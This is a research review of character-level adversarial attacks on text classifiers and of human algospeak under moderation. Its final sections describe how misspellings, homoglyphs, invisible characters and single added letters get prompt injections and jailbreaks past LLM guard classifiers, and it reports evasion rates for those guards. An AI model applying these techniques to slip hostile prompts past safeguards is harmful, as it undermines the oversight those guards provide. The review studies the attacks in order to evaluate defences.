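For the word-based network, 30 edits changed about 16% of the words in an average email. The type of misspelling made little difference, because the network again converted nearly all misspellings to the same "unknown" token. Texts altered to fool one network also cut the accuracy of similar networks from about 90% to between 20% and 50%, so an attacker could prepare them on a similar network instead of the target.

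An accuracy of 25.8% is worse than random guessing between two classes, but the other 74.2% can't be read as an evasion rate because DeepWordBug looks for any wrong label. The errors can include ordinary emails that the attack caused to be classified as spam, which wouldn't help a spammer. Gao and colleagues kept the number of edits low, reasoning that people can read text with a few typos, but thirty edits would change a text message far more than a long email.

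*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries five changes on each important word and keeps whichever lowers the classifier's confidence most. Four are character-level changes, and the fifth replaces the word with a related one, so the overall success rate doesn't measure misspelling alone. The attack limits how far the text's meaning may drift, as estimated by software, rather than the number of edits. On film reviews, it changed the verdicts of Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services in 100% of cases. The paper also attacked toxicity detectors, including Perspective.

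TextBugger included a reading test in which people correctly recognized 94.9% of the altered texts. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, and nearly 98% of the web addresses in one dataset, and calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. Researchers presenting a rival attack have reason to be harsh, and a reader can understand a text while noticing that something is badly wrong with it. The objection about web addresses is harder to dismiss, because spam with a broken link fails even if it reaches the inbox.

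Both attacks use the classifier's score to find the important words, and TextBugger also checks the score after every trial edit. People who post on a social network rarely see a score and find out, at most, whether the post stays up. The experiments therefore measure how much a program that can see the score can change it. Data from real comments would be needed to tell whether people write anything like the program's output.

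### Look-alike and invisible characters

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) presented VIPER, an attack that needs no score. It gives every character, whatever the word, the same fixed probability p of being replaced by a visually similar one. Even a low p damages many words. The chance that at least one of the six letters in "camera" changes is 1 − (1 − p)⁶, which is about 47% at p = 0.1 and 95% at p = 0.4.

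Six university employees and students tried to restore altered sentences, and even at p = 0.8 they got at least 93% of the characters right on average. When the only change was an accent on each affected letter, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, slightly more than the 72.5% for unaltered text, where most errors were simple copying mistakes. This is good evidence that the altered text is readable, though it comes from a few practised readers working with ordinary prose.

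The performance drop of up to 82% in Eger and colleagues' abstract comes from tasks other than toxicity classification. Toxicity classification was affected least of the four tasks they tested, and lost 30% of its original score only at p = 0.9. The score was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so AUC can't fall nearly as far as the measures for the other tasks.

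At p = 0.1, about 24% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score, and 3% of harmless ones received a higher score. The 24% is not an evasion rate, because a comment with a lower score may still be classified as toxic. In 55% of the successful cases, VIPER had by chance altered one of the 20 offensive words on the researchers' list. An attacker who chose which words to alter would presumably need fewer changes.

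#### Text that looks the same

Invisible characters don't affect readability because the text on screen looks the same. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) inserted them into the negative words of 1,094 hateful tweets, placing either one in the middle of each word or one between every two letters. They tested the tweets on 12 commercial language services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and counted 11 as vulnerable.

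That headline result needs careful interpretation because the 12 services included sentiment analysis and translation, and a service counted as vulnerable if its output changed noticeably. Pajola and Conti called the two toxicity services "highly resistant".

| Toxicity service | Median score, unaltered | One invisible character per word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
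| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

With a median of 0.83, Perspective still rated most of these tweets as very probably toxic. Some may have dropped below a website's cutoff, but the medians don't show how many.

Pajola and Conti also trained their own sentiment classifiers, which show why systems differ so much. A word-based network misclassified 6.9% of negative tweets as positive before the attack and 37.8% after it added one invisible character to each negative word. If the tweets misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the attack flipped about a third of those the network had first classified correctly. A character-based network that dropped unknown characters was unaffected, because dropping them restored the original text. In a similar network that kept them as "unknown", the error rate rose from 7.6% to 21.3% when the attack put an invisible character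 between every two letters.

Boucher and colleagues went further in "Bad Characters" (2022) by combining invisible characters, homoglyphs, and control characters that delete or reorder text on screen. Their method, as described in *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), uses a search program that proposes changes, observes the classifier's output and keeps the changes that most reduce its confidence in the correct answer, up to a fixed number. *Fact-Saboteurs* used this method to hide evidence from automated fact-checkers. The search often changed names and main verbs, the words on which a claim depends, although it was not programmed to target them.

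*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested whether invisible characters and homoglyphs survive in text messages, since an app or network might strip them along the way. Both arrived intact over SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. Spammers could therefore use them, whether or not many do.

### Spacing, look-alikes and new words on the same classifiers

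Almost every study so far used its own classifiers and measure, so the attacks can't be ranked by comparing figures across studies. In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) tested several of the attacks on the same 240 offensive tweets and five classifiers. Two of the classifiers, NULI and Vradivchev, build on BERT, a language model that was standard for classification at the time. MIDAS combines three older kinds of neural network, and the other two are Perspective and a plain list of offensive words.

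The first row of numbers gives the share of offensive tweets that each system caught. The other rows give the drop in that share in percentage points, so a negative number means the system caught more than before.

| Change | NULI | Vradivchev | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (share caught) | 61% | 69% | 66% | 68% | 54% | |
| Space after every character | −6 | 8 | 51 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
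| All spaces removed | −6 | 8 | 66 | 34 | 0 | 20 |
| Spaces removed, "love" added | 0 | 14 | 64 | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| VIPER, p = 0.1 | 16 | 30 | 19 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| VIPER, p = 0.4 | 55 | 66 | 58 | 54 | 39 | 54 |
| Word replacement | 26 | 37 | 29 | 27 | 16 | 27 |

Changes to spacing severely degraded MIDAS's performance but hardly affected the BERT classifiers. This is because NULI, Vradivchev and the word list all used software that divides text into words again before classification, regardless of where the spaces are, and MIDAS did not. Gröndahl and colleagues' most dramatic result therefore depended at least as much on the lack of this step as on the type of classifier.

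VIPER at p = 0.4 was by far the strongest attack. It cut the share of tweets caught by NULI from 61% to 6%, and by Perspective from 68% to 14%. VIPER lost this lead when Rusert and colleagues converted the odd characters back to standard letters before classification.

Their own attack replaced offensive words with related ones, chosen with the help of a different classifier from the one under attack. The table averages over several of these helper classifiers. They found replacements by training on deleted tweets that four of the five target systems had failed to flag. The attack didn't depend on those tweets, since general-purpose word data worked about as well, with an average drop of 28 points. Some of the replacements were misspellings that Twitter users had invented, so replacing a word and respelling it overlap here.

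For the reading test, Rusert and colleagues applied word replacement to 50 tweets from a second, larger dataset. Crowdworkers found 70% of the altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals, but only 62% of the altered tweets fully kept their meaning. Replacing a word can get a sentence past the classifier partly by making it less offensive, whereas substituting look-alike characters leaves the wording intact.

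### How much change a reader can take

Most of these attacks limit the number of edits, on the assumption that text with few edits stays readable. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*. They replaced characters in common English words with look-alikes from more than 100 scripts, showed crowdworkers two altered versions of a word without the original, and asked which was easier to read, or whether both or neither were legible.

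The amount of change was a poor guide to legibility. A simple model given only the fraction of letters changed and the substitutes' ranks in the list of look-alikes judged legibility correctly 68% of the time. A model that took images of the words as input and was trained on the crowdworkers' answers reached 87%. All three human judges chose the same answer for only 49% of the test pairs, although at least two agreed on 93%.

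A limit on edits can therefore let through some changes that nobody can read, which inflates an attack's success, and exclude heavily altered words that people read easily. On 2,000 Wikipedia comments, variants that Seth and colleagues' model predicted to be legible hurt the toxicity classifier Detoxify more than VIPER's did. VIPER may thus have understated the danger from legible text, even though its heavier settings sometimes produced words that were hard to read. The crowdworkers saw single words, while Eger and colleagues' volunteers read whole sentences, which give a reader more context. This may be why Seth and colleagues judge VIPER's text less readable than Eger and colleagues do.

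Accents barely affected Detoxify, because its BERT tokenizer strips most of them, but in Rusert and colleagues' tests, accents at p = 0.4 lowered the two BERT classifiers' scores by 54 and 63 points. BERT tokenizers can keep or remove accents depending on their settings, which may fully explain the difference. If so, neither result applies to BERT classifiers in general.

### A dose-response curve for homoglyphs

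The newest experiment of this kind, from October 2026, attacks an AI-text detector built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* replaced increasing shares of the characters in machine-written texts with homoglyphs and recorded how many texts the detector then classified as human-written. The detector had flagged every text before the change, so the two ways of counting evasion give the same rate here.

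| Characters replaced | Average swaps per text | Texts that evade | Detector's mean score | Five-letter words hit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 | 0% |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 | 23% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 | 41% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 | 56% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 | 67% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 | 83% |

The last column assumes that swaps fall at random, so at replacement rate r a five-letter word has a 1 − (1 − r)⁵ chance of containing at least one swap.

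Evasion rises fastest between 5% and 10%, where about 15 more swaps add 19 percentage points. The next 15 swaps add 8 points, and the 15 after that add 1. An attacker gains almost nothing beyond 15%, and the extra homoglyphs make the text easier to detect with software that looks for mixed alphabets. The paper does not give the number of texts tested. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 41% would run from roughly 31% to 51%, so the step from 40% to 41% could easily be chance, but the rise from 13% to about 40% would be clear.

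Evasion does not change between 20% and 30%, even though the calculated share of damaged words rises from 67% to 83%. The plateau is therefore not explained by a lack of intact words left to damage.

At every replacement rate, the mean score is almost equal to the share of texts that the detector still flags: 0.868 and 87%, 0.682 and 68%, 0.590 and 59%. This is as expected if nearly every text scores close to either 0 or 1. The fall in the mean from 0.98 to 0.59 therefore suggests that about four in ten texts drop from near 1 to near 0, rather than that the typical text looks somewhat more human. The other six hardly change, however many characters the attack replaces.

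The detector may still flag those six in ten texts because "machine" is its default output for certain kinds of writing, with or without homoglyphs. It also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written. The data came in equal parts from five sources, some formal, such as scientific abstracts, and some casual, such as Reddit posts. If homoglyphs change the detector's label for the casual texts but not the formal ones, the plateau near 40% would result from the mix of sources, and a different mix would change it. Evasion rates for each source would show whether this is the case.

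Three rounds of paraphrasing, which changes the wording but not the characters, got only 5% of machine-written texts past the same detector, and translating them through French and German and back got 2% past. So this detector was far more sensitive to character codes than to wording. The 41% figure is for unprocessed input. Mapping the homoglyphs back to Latin letters before running the detector removed most of the effect.

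## How social media users alter spellings under moderation

Users of a social network rarely find out how its filter treated their posts, and the platform may show a post to fewer people without telling its author (shadowbanning). People still respell words, or otherwise alter or replace them, to avoid moderation, a practice called algospeak. Researchers have studied it by collecting posts, interviewing creators and recording chats, but they can rarely see what the filter does with what people write.

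### Hashtags after a ban

In 2012 Instagram stopped returning search results for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and put a warning in front of others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, examined how users responded, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They looked for recognizable respellings of the restricted tags. A ban on one exact spelling doesn't cover its variants, so people could still find each other through a variant until Instagram restricted that too.

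The variants became more complex over the years. If #camera were banned, for example, users might first switch to #kamera and later to #kammerra. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used variants. Users also expressed more self-harm, toxicity and vulnerability in the tags they added alongside the variants.

The data don't show that the ban made things worse. People who respell a tag are probably more committed than those who give up when a search returns nothing, so a ban that drove away casual visitors without changing anyone else's behaviour would also leave a more active and more extreme group under the variants. Finding out what would have happened without the ban would require data on similar tags that Instagram never restricted, or restricted later. It would also require knowing what became of the people who stopped posting,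 which a collection of posts can't show.

Users may also have motives other than evasion. A companion study, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), found that newcomers drove the shift towards spellings further from the original, and that posts with such spellings received more likes. Changing one letter is enough to escape an exact-match ban, so more elaborate spellings add little unless the platform also bans the simple variants. Some users may have chosen them to show that they belonged to the group, though the ban could still have prompted the first altered spellings.

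### What creators give as their reasons

Interviews let researchers ask users about their intent. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 creators in June and July 2022. The researchers first listed 70 known examples of algospeak, such as "auti$m" for "autism" and "blink in lio" for "link in bio", then searched TikTok for videos that used them and contacted the creators. The creators interviewed had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and 15 of them lived in the United States.

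Most of the creators had received at least one notice that a video broke TikTok's rules, for reasons such as nudity, harassment or dangerous acts. Penalties ranged from removal of the video to a permanent ban. The creators considered all of these videos harmless, and many of the videos dealt with sex education, books or gay and lesbian life. They respelled words to keep the system from misclassifying videos they believed the rules allowed. The altered word can look identical when someone makes the same edit to post abuse.

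Five creators also believed that TikTok had shadowbanned them. Three others doubted that shadowbanning was common, and thought people might be blaming the algorithm for videos that had attracted few viewers. One of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Creators could not tell which was true, because a shadowbanned video and an unpopular one look the same to them. One creator estimated that respelling worked about 90% of the time, but could not have known how the same videos would have done with ordinary spelling.

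Several creators thought that TikTok could now detect the common respellings, and they had switched to emoji, gestures or entirely new words, which they expected to be harder to detect. If they were right, people start with character-level changes and abandon them once the filter can detect them. Six creators were frustrated at feeling forced to use algospeak, and one of them complained of spending more time avoiding the filter than making genuine, helpful videos. Five said that their audiences found algospeak funny.

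The sample can't show how common respelling is or how well it works, because the researchers recruited only people who already used it and found them through videos that were still online. The search was less likely to find creators who respelled a word and lost the video anyway, or creators who never respelled anything and had no trouble.

### Captions in Chinese film summaries

A much larger study, *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), concerns Chinese creators, who must consider both the platform's rules and the state's. It draws on 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots. Of these channels, 73 also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with a much larger audience. The creators speak the plot aloud and print it as captions in the picture, so they can alter a word in the caption and still say it normally.

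Zhao looked only for words in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters. The letters usually come from Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in the Latin alphabet. For example, 精灵 (*jingling*, "elf") becomes 精L, and 第一 (*diyi*, "first") becomes d一. Software extracted the captions, and a version of GPT-4o tuned on 20 examples picked out suspicious words and guessed the originals. Zhao then checked every entry by hand and kept 2,067 altered terms. The method misses emoji, skipped words and euphemisms, so the counts are a lower bound for algospeak as a whole.

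About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Even words that creators sometimes altered usually appeared in their normal form. Zhao's counts for all topics add up to about 90,000 altered uses out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%. Words about killing had the highest rate, at 5.5%, followed by words about poison and drugs at 4.3%. Words about money had a rate of only 1.1%. Most creators altered words sparingly, but 30% of the channels altered more than a tenth of the listed words they used.

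#### Did the creators guess the rules correctly?

Zhao could not see Douyin's filter, so Zhao used Cizhua and Check51, two commercial services that creators use to check text for risky words before posting. Zhao restored the original words in a random 5% of the captions and submitted those captions to both services. At least one service flagged 61 (36%) of the 171 words that creators had altered. The 171 are presumably distinct words, because a 5% sample should contain several thousand altered uses.

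Cizhua also raised 947 flags on words that the creators had not altered, and Check51 raised 3,116. Creators and services therefore disagreed in both directions, and neither is a reliable guide to what the platform blocks. Zhao points out that a company that sells warnings has a reason to give too many. Cizhua most often flagged words as uncivilized or violent, while Check51 most often cited China's advertising law or known penalty cases.

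That law forbids absolute claims such as "best" or "first" in advertisements. Creators of film summaries altered such words about 10,000 times, although their videos are not advertisements. A vice-president of Douyin has said that the restriction applies only to online selling and that the circulating lists of forbidden words are largely rumour. Douyin has also said that it can recognize altered words. If both statements are true, much of the respelling is unnecessary, and the rest does not hide the words from Douyin. But a platform would have reason to discourage respelling even if the statements were false, and the creators evidently did not believe Douyin.

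Zhao expected creators to be more careful in videos with paid promotions, where they had more to lose. Only 498 videos had promotions, and their overall alteration rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than that of comparable videos. But the direction of the difference depended on the topic. Creators altered superlatives 3.0% of the time in videos with promotions, compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. For words about the police, the rates were 1.3% and 3.3%. Creators may have altered more superlatives in response to the advertising law, which does apply to videos with promotions. Zhao found no good explanation for the decrease on other topics.

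It is also unclear which filter the creators had in mind. The videos came from YouTube, but many creators seem to make one version for several platforms, in which case the strictest platform determines the spelling everywhere. A word altered on YouTube may therefore have nothing to do with YouTube's moderation. Zhao's list also contained almost no political names or terms. Creators may avoid these subjects altogether because they expect that no respelling would protect them, and a study of altered words would not detect that avoidance.

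### A filter that users can see

On Roblox, a gaming platform that many children use, the chat filter replaces blocked text with "###", so users know at once that text was blocked and can try again. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, made screen recordings of the chat in four popular games and extracted about 2 million messages from 105,000 users. The filter had masked text in 88,273 of them, or about 4%.

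The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before. These users spread a sentence over several messages, used code words, replaced letters with digits and tried other spellings. Some tested one version after another against the filter. A masked message followed by a respelled one is much better evidence of intent than an unusual spelling alone, because the user has just seen the filter mask the original.

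It also shows that some altered messages get through, since a person watching the screen could read them. But the recordings can't be used to calculate an evasion rate, because a failed respelling leaves only "###", and no one can tell whether the user typed the word normally or altered it. The sample of 94 users can't be used to estimate how common evasion is either, because the researchers chose people who had already triggered the filter and stopped adding more once no new techniques appeared.

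The messages were recorded from a screen, and the software that turned the images into text removed messages that were more than 85% similar to another, to avoid counting the same line twice. Two attempts that differ by one letter could be that similar, so the data may understate how often people retry. Homoglyphs and invisible characters would also be hard or impossible to recognize in an image of the text. The same is true of Zhao's captions, though invisible characters would serve no purpose there because the words are already part of the image.

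### Human spellings and laboratory spellings

Laboratory attacks are realistic only if people alter words in similar ways. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Perturbations in the Wild* by collecting more than 600,000 spelling variants from 18 million texts, including tweets, Wikipedia discussions, Reddit posts, news comments and search queries. They chose sources with a lot of offensive language because they expected people to disguise words there.

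Their method, called ANTHRO, groups words by sound. It keeps the first letters of a word, drops the later vowels and gives consonants that sound alike the same digit. It also treats some symbols as the letters they resemble. With two letters kept, "camera", "cammera" and "c@mera" all become CA560. The method then keeps only words within a set number of single-character edits of the original. For their attacks, Le and colleagues kept two letters and allowed one edit.

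The method finds many natural variants but misses others, such as "Kamera", because changing the first letter changes the word's code. It also picks up ordinary typing errors, which have nothing to do with moderation, and the total of 600,000 counts different capitalizations separately. Still, the collection shows habits that hardly appear in the laboratory attacks, such as repeating a letter several times, hyphenating a word or capitalizing part of it to make a point.

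Le and colleagues then generated variants of offensive words with ANTHRO and with three laboratory attacks, and checked how many of these variants people actually used. For Reddit, they took five common words and counted a variant only if at least 50 different people had written it. They also searched 34 million news comments for variants of more than 3,000 words.

| Source of the variants | In use on Reddit | Found in news comments |
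|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO (mined from real text) | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |

The Reddit figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug come from only 31 variants each, but the news comments confirm the result with about 19,000 each. People rarely write the accented and look-alike letters that VIPER inserts, probably because they are awkward to type on an ordinary keyboard. TextBugger imitates typing errors, and about half of its variants for the five words were in use. The share was much lower in the news comments, which suggests that the five words are unusual in being very common insults, with so many misspellings that a random one is likely to be in use already.

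Part of ANTHRO's advantage comes from drawing its variants from real text, including about 2 million texts from Reddit itself. The news comparison is probably fairer, because Le and colleagues describe a news collection of the same size, used in a later test, as separate from the texts they mined. ANTHRO's share in the news comparison was still about eight times TextBugger's.

People also preferred the mined spellings. Le and colleagues showed crowdworkers and professional annotators pairs of altered comments, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger. Participants more often chose the ANTHRO comment as closer to the original meaning and as more likely to have been written by a human. For example, the annotators found "faiilure" more natural than "faioure". Some judged a spelling by whether they had seen it online before.

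Even with realistic spellings, ANTHRO was about as effective as TextBugger when the text wasn't cleaned beforehand. It changed the verdict on 71% to 93% of the offensive texts that two types of classifier had initially caught, compared with 72% to 94% for TextBugger. But both attacks used the classifier's output to choose words and spellings, which an ordinary user can't do.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments, replaced words at random with mined human spellings, and ran the comments through Google's Perspective. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of each comment altered, and to 0.82 with half altered. They call the score precision, but because every comment was toxic, it is presumably the share that Perspective recognized. The score fell to 0.12 when an attack searched for the most damaging edits, including TextBugger's. Human spellings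 alone therefore did fairly little harm to this classifier, and most of the damage came from the search. Real users fall between random replacement and a deliberate search, because they choose which words to alter and can learn from one another which spellings work.

### When respelling also loses the reader

Every further edit may help a text past the filter, but it may also make the text harder to read. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this trade-off with two falling S-shaped curves. One gives the share of readers who still understand a text after d alterations:

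U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here β is the number of alterations at which half the readers are lost, and α sets how steeply the curve falls. They call the point where most readers no longer follow the text the Majority Understandable Modulation. It depends on the audience, since people who share a slang or a history can read more heavily altered text. The second curve, D(d), gives the chance that a filter still detects the text. A writer who wants to reach as many people as possible would choose the d that maximizes

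U(d) × (1 − D(d))

This best point depends on both thresholds, although Fillies and colleagues expect it to lie just below the readers' threshold. If the two curves are equally steep, the product peaks halfway between the thresholds. Evasion works well when the filter fails after far fewer alterations than readers do. Suppose α is 1, the filter misses half the texts after 2 alterations, and half the readers stop understanding after 4. The writer's best choice is then 3 alterations, and about 53% of readers receive a text that they understand. If the thresholds are reversed, the best choice is still 3, but only about 7% of readers do.

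To test the idea, the researchers wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered up to five important words in each, using seven strategies that ranged from misspelling to emoji and code words, which produced 700 texts. They then had seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether each text contained misinformation and try to restore the original words. No human readers took part, so the experiment doesn't show at what point most people stop understanding the text.

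Misspelling hardly hid the texts from these models. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the sentences with all five words misspelled, and for six of the seven models, the estimated number of misspellings needed to make the model miss half the sentences was beyond the tested range. Sound-based respellings gave a similar result. Code words worked much better, with two to four usually enough to make a model miss half the sentences. This fits the TikTok creators' impression that new words keep working longer than altered spellings.

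With code words, though, the models could no longer restore half the replaced words after about one substitution, well before they stopped flagging the sentences. A writer trying to evade moderation while still being understood needs the reverse. People might do better than the models, which lacked the shared history that lets a community read its own code words easily. A missed sentence is also not always an error, because if an emoji replaces the word that makes a claim false, the sentence may no longer contain any misinformation for someone who doesn't know the code.

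Models are a doubtful substitute for human readers of misspelled text because they can read some text that people can't. The results for restoring misspelled text were so erratic that, for some models, the fitted curve matched them less well than a flat line would have. The models are also unusually capable filters. Roblox checks billions of messages a day in real time, and a system built for that volume may read altered spellings less well than the models in this experiment.

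Older experiments suggest that look-alike letters can get text past a filter well before they make it unreadable to people. In Eger and colleagues' study, readers could still restore text after VIPER had replaced most of its characters. In Rusert and colleagues' tests, replacing a much smaller share got most offensive tweets past Perspective. The studies used different texts and versions of the attack, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between reader and filter is wide. However, Le and colleagues hardly ever found people using look-alike letters.

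## Experiments on classifiers that guard language models

For an attack to succeed, the altered text must get past the guard classifier and still work on the model behind it, but most experiments on guards measure only whether the text gets past the guard. Some guards check for prompt injections and jailbreaks, while others check for harmful content in general.

### Twelve changes, six detectors

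In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, the published version of their study, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) applied twelve kinds of character change to 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks and ran the results through six detectors. On average across the twelve changes, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield let through 72% of the altered injections and 60% of the altered jailbreaks. ProtectAI's first detector let through 77% of the injections, but its second version let through only 20%.

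These averages include the two changes that hide the whole text in invisible codes. If all twelve changes count equally and those two always succeeded, the other ten got an average of 66% of the injections past Azure, 72% past ProtectAI's first detector and 4% past its second. If the hidden text never got through, the other ten averaged 24% against the second ProtectAI detector. In either case, ordinary respellings get most injections past Azure and ProtectAI's first detector, but relatively few past its second.

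The percentages are shares of all altered texts, including any that a detector had already missed in the original spelling. ProtectAI's second version may therefore have improved partly because it detects more injections regardless of spelling.

A detector can also have a low evasion rate because it treats all odd-looking text as an attack. Only a test on harmless altered text would reveal this.

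Hackett and colleagues also tried altering the words that most influenced a detector's decision. An attacker can't see inside a commercial service, but ranking words by their influence on an openly available detector made attacks on closed ones more successful. Gao and colleagues similarly found in 2018 that texts altered to fool one network often fooled others. Keeping a guard's internals secret therefore offers limited protection.

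### One extra letter

Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) tested a much smaller change in *TokenBreak*, the full paper behind HiddenLayer's report. Their program finds the words that most affect a classifier's output and adds one letter to the front of each. They ran it on nine classifiers, one for each combination of three tasks and three tokenizers, with 1,000 texts per classifier. They counted evasion only among texts that the classifier had caught before the change. The last column below also includes the texts it had already missed.

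| Task | Tokenizer | Caught before | Evasion among those caught | All texts that pass (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62% | 2% | 39% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 59% | 12% | 48% |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| Spam | BPE | 98% | 4% | 6% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99% | 79% | 79% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Toxicity | BPE | 78% | 25% | 41% |
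| Toxicity | WordPiece | 79% | 76% | 81% |
| Toxicity | Unigram | 88% | 0% | 12% |

The attack never worked on a Unigram classifier. Yet the Unigram injection detector let through more texts than the other two, because it missed 64% of the unaltered texts. Some of those may not have been injections, since the texts came from an online game that challenges players to attack a chatbot, and players probably also send it ordinary messages.

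The table doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because each tokenizer came with its own model family and the classifiers probably differed in their training data. Evasion rates for the WordPiece classifiers varied from 12% to 79% by task, nearly as much as rates varied between tokenizers. A toxicity classification may be easy to change because it often depends on one or two words, while the signs of an injection are spread over a phrase. That wouldn't explain the spam results, where the BPE classifiers were evaded far less often than the WordPiece ones.

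A toxic comment that Schulz and colleagues traced provides better evidence. After the change, only the Unigram tokenizer kept the comment's two offensive words whole, and only the Unigram classifier still labeled the comment toxic. These tokenizers distinguish a token that begins a word from one inside it, so the words were not quite the same tokens as before, but the classifier evidently recognized them anyway.

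As a defence, Schulz and colleagues also split the text with a Unigram tokenizer before giving it to the BPE and WordPiece classifiers. Evasion fell although the classifiers stayed the same, so how the text is split must account for part of the difference.

### Why Unigram guards resisted one attack and failed against others

ProtectAI's first detector also has a Unigram tokenizer, yet it let through 77% of the altered injections. The difference between the two studies is in how they altered the text. Adding a letter to the front of a word leaves the original word intact, so a Unigram tokenizer can still isolate it, while accents, homoglyphs and spaces between letters change the word itself.

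Average evasion on injections fell from 77% for ProtectAI's first version to 20% for its second. The tokenizer also can't explain this difference, because both versions build on DeBERTa-v3 and therefore use the same type of tokenizer. The most likely cause is the training data. A guard's record on altered text is probably a better basis for choosing it than its tokenizer.

Part of the conflict may come from how the studies counted successes. TokenBreak scored 0% against a Unigram injection detector that missed 64% of the texts even before they were altered. Counted over all texts, an attack that changed nothing would have scored 64% on that detector, not far below the rates in Hackett and colleagues' study.

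Attackers can also tailor text changes to Unigram tokenizers. Schulz and colleagues mention one such attack, Tokenization Confusion, which Chester aimed at Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and other guards that use these tokenizers. They add that the target model often cannot fully understand the altered text. If so, Unigram may still make attacks harder, because the changes that defeat it also do more damage to the message.

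### Tests of newer guards

Most of these detectors are small classifiers from 2025 or earlier. Many newer guards are language models trained to judge a request or an answer. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 15 such guards on Russian requests, both in ordinary form and after eight kinds of change. It also tested harmless requests, so the results show whether a guard recognizes harm or flags anything strange.

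| Guard (parameters) | Harmful requests missed, ordinary | Missed, altered | Harmless requests flagged, ordinary | Flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6 billion) | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6 billion) | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
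| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

The larger Qwen3Guard missed 15% of the altered requests. If it missed every altered version of the requests it had missed unaltered, the changes hid about 8% of the requests it had originally caught. This is far better than most results in Hackett and colleagues' study, though the guards, language and changes differ. The rates are averages over eight changes, the two mildest of which put the whole request in capitals or in lower case.

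Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests after the text was altered than before, but it also flagged more than three times as many harmless ones. Measuring only evasion would therefore make the alterations look like they improved the classifier. It seems to have treated strange text as a sign of harm.

The columns for harmless requests exaggerate this effect somewhat, because the ordinary set included thousands of requests that Oblakov and colleagues never altered. Of the 450 harmless requests they did alter, their own guard flagged 5% before the changes and 14% after. It flagged 17% when the only change was putting the request in capitals, so someone who left caps lock on would have harmless requests flagged about three times as often as usual.

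Oblakov and colleagues report results by type of change only for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. It missed 30.7% of harmful requests after an informal rewrite, which changes the wording, but only 4.6% to 13.6% after each of the other seven changes. Excluding the rewrites, it missed about 10% of altered requests, compared with 4% of the same requests before alteration. The guard had an advantage on the character-level changes because its developers had trained it on most of them and not on the rewrites. The results still suggest that a guard can learn to handle known misspellings but stay weak against new phrasing.

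HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers built this test and used it while developing the model, so its low miss rate deserves less weight than the results for its competitors. They also fixed every change in advance, and an attacker who could try several versions of a request and keep the best would get through more often.

#### Older attacks on commercial moderation

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, reran DeepWordBug and TextBugger on 13 moderation systems, including general chat models used to judge text. The test set contained 249 short harmful sentences. Where the study reports five kinds of harm separately, the table gives the range across them. The last column covers a different attack, which changes a text's layout.

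| System | Missed in plain text | Missed after DeepWordBug | Missed after TextBugger | Missed after layout attack, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 2–25% | 22.5% | 21.9% | 100% |
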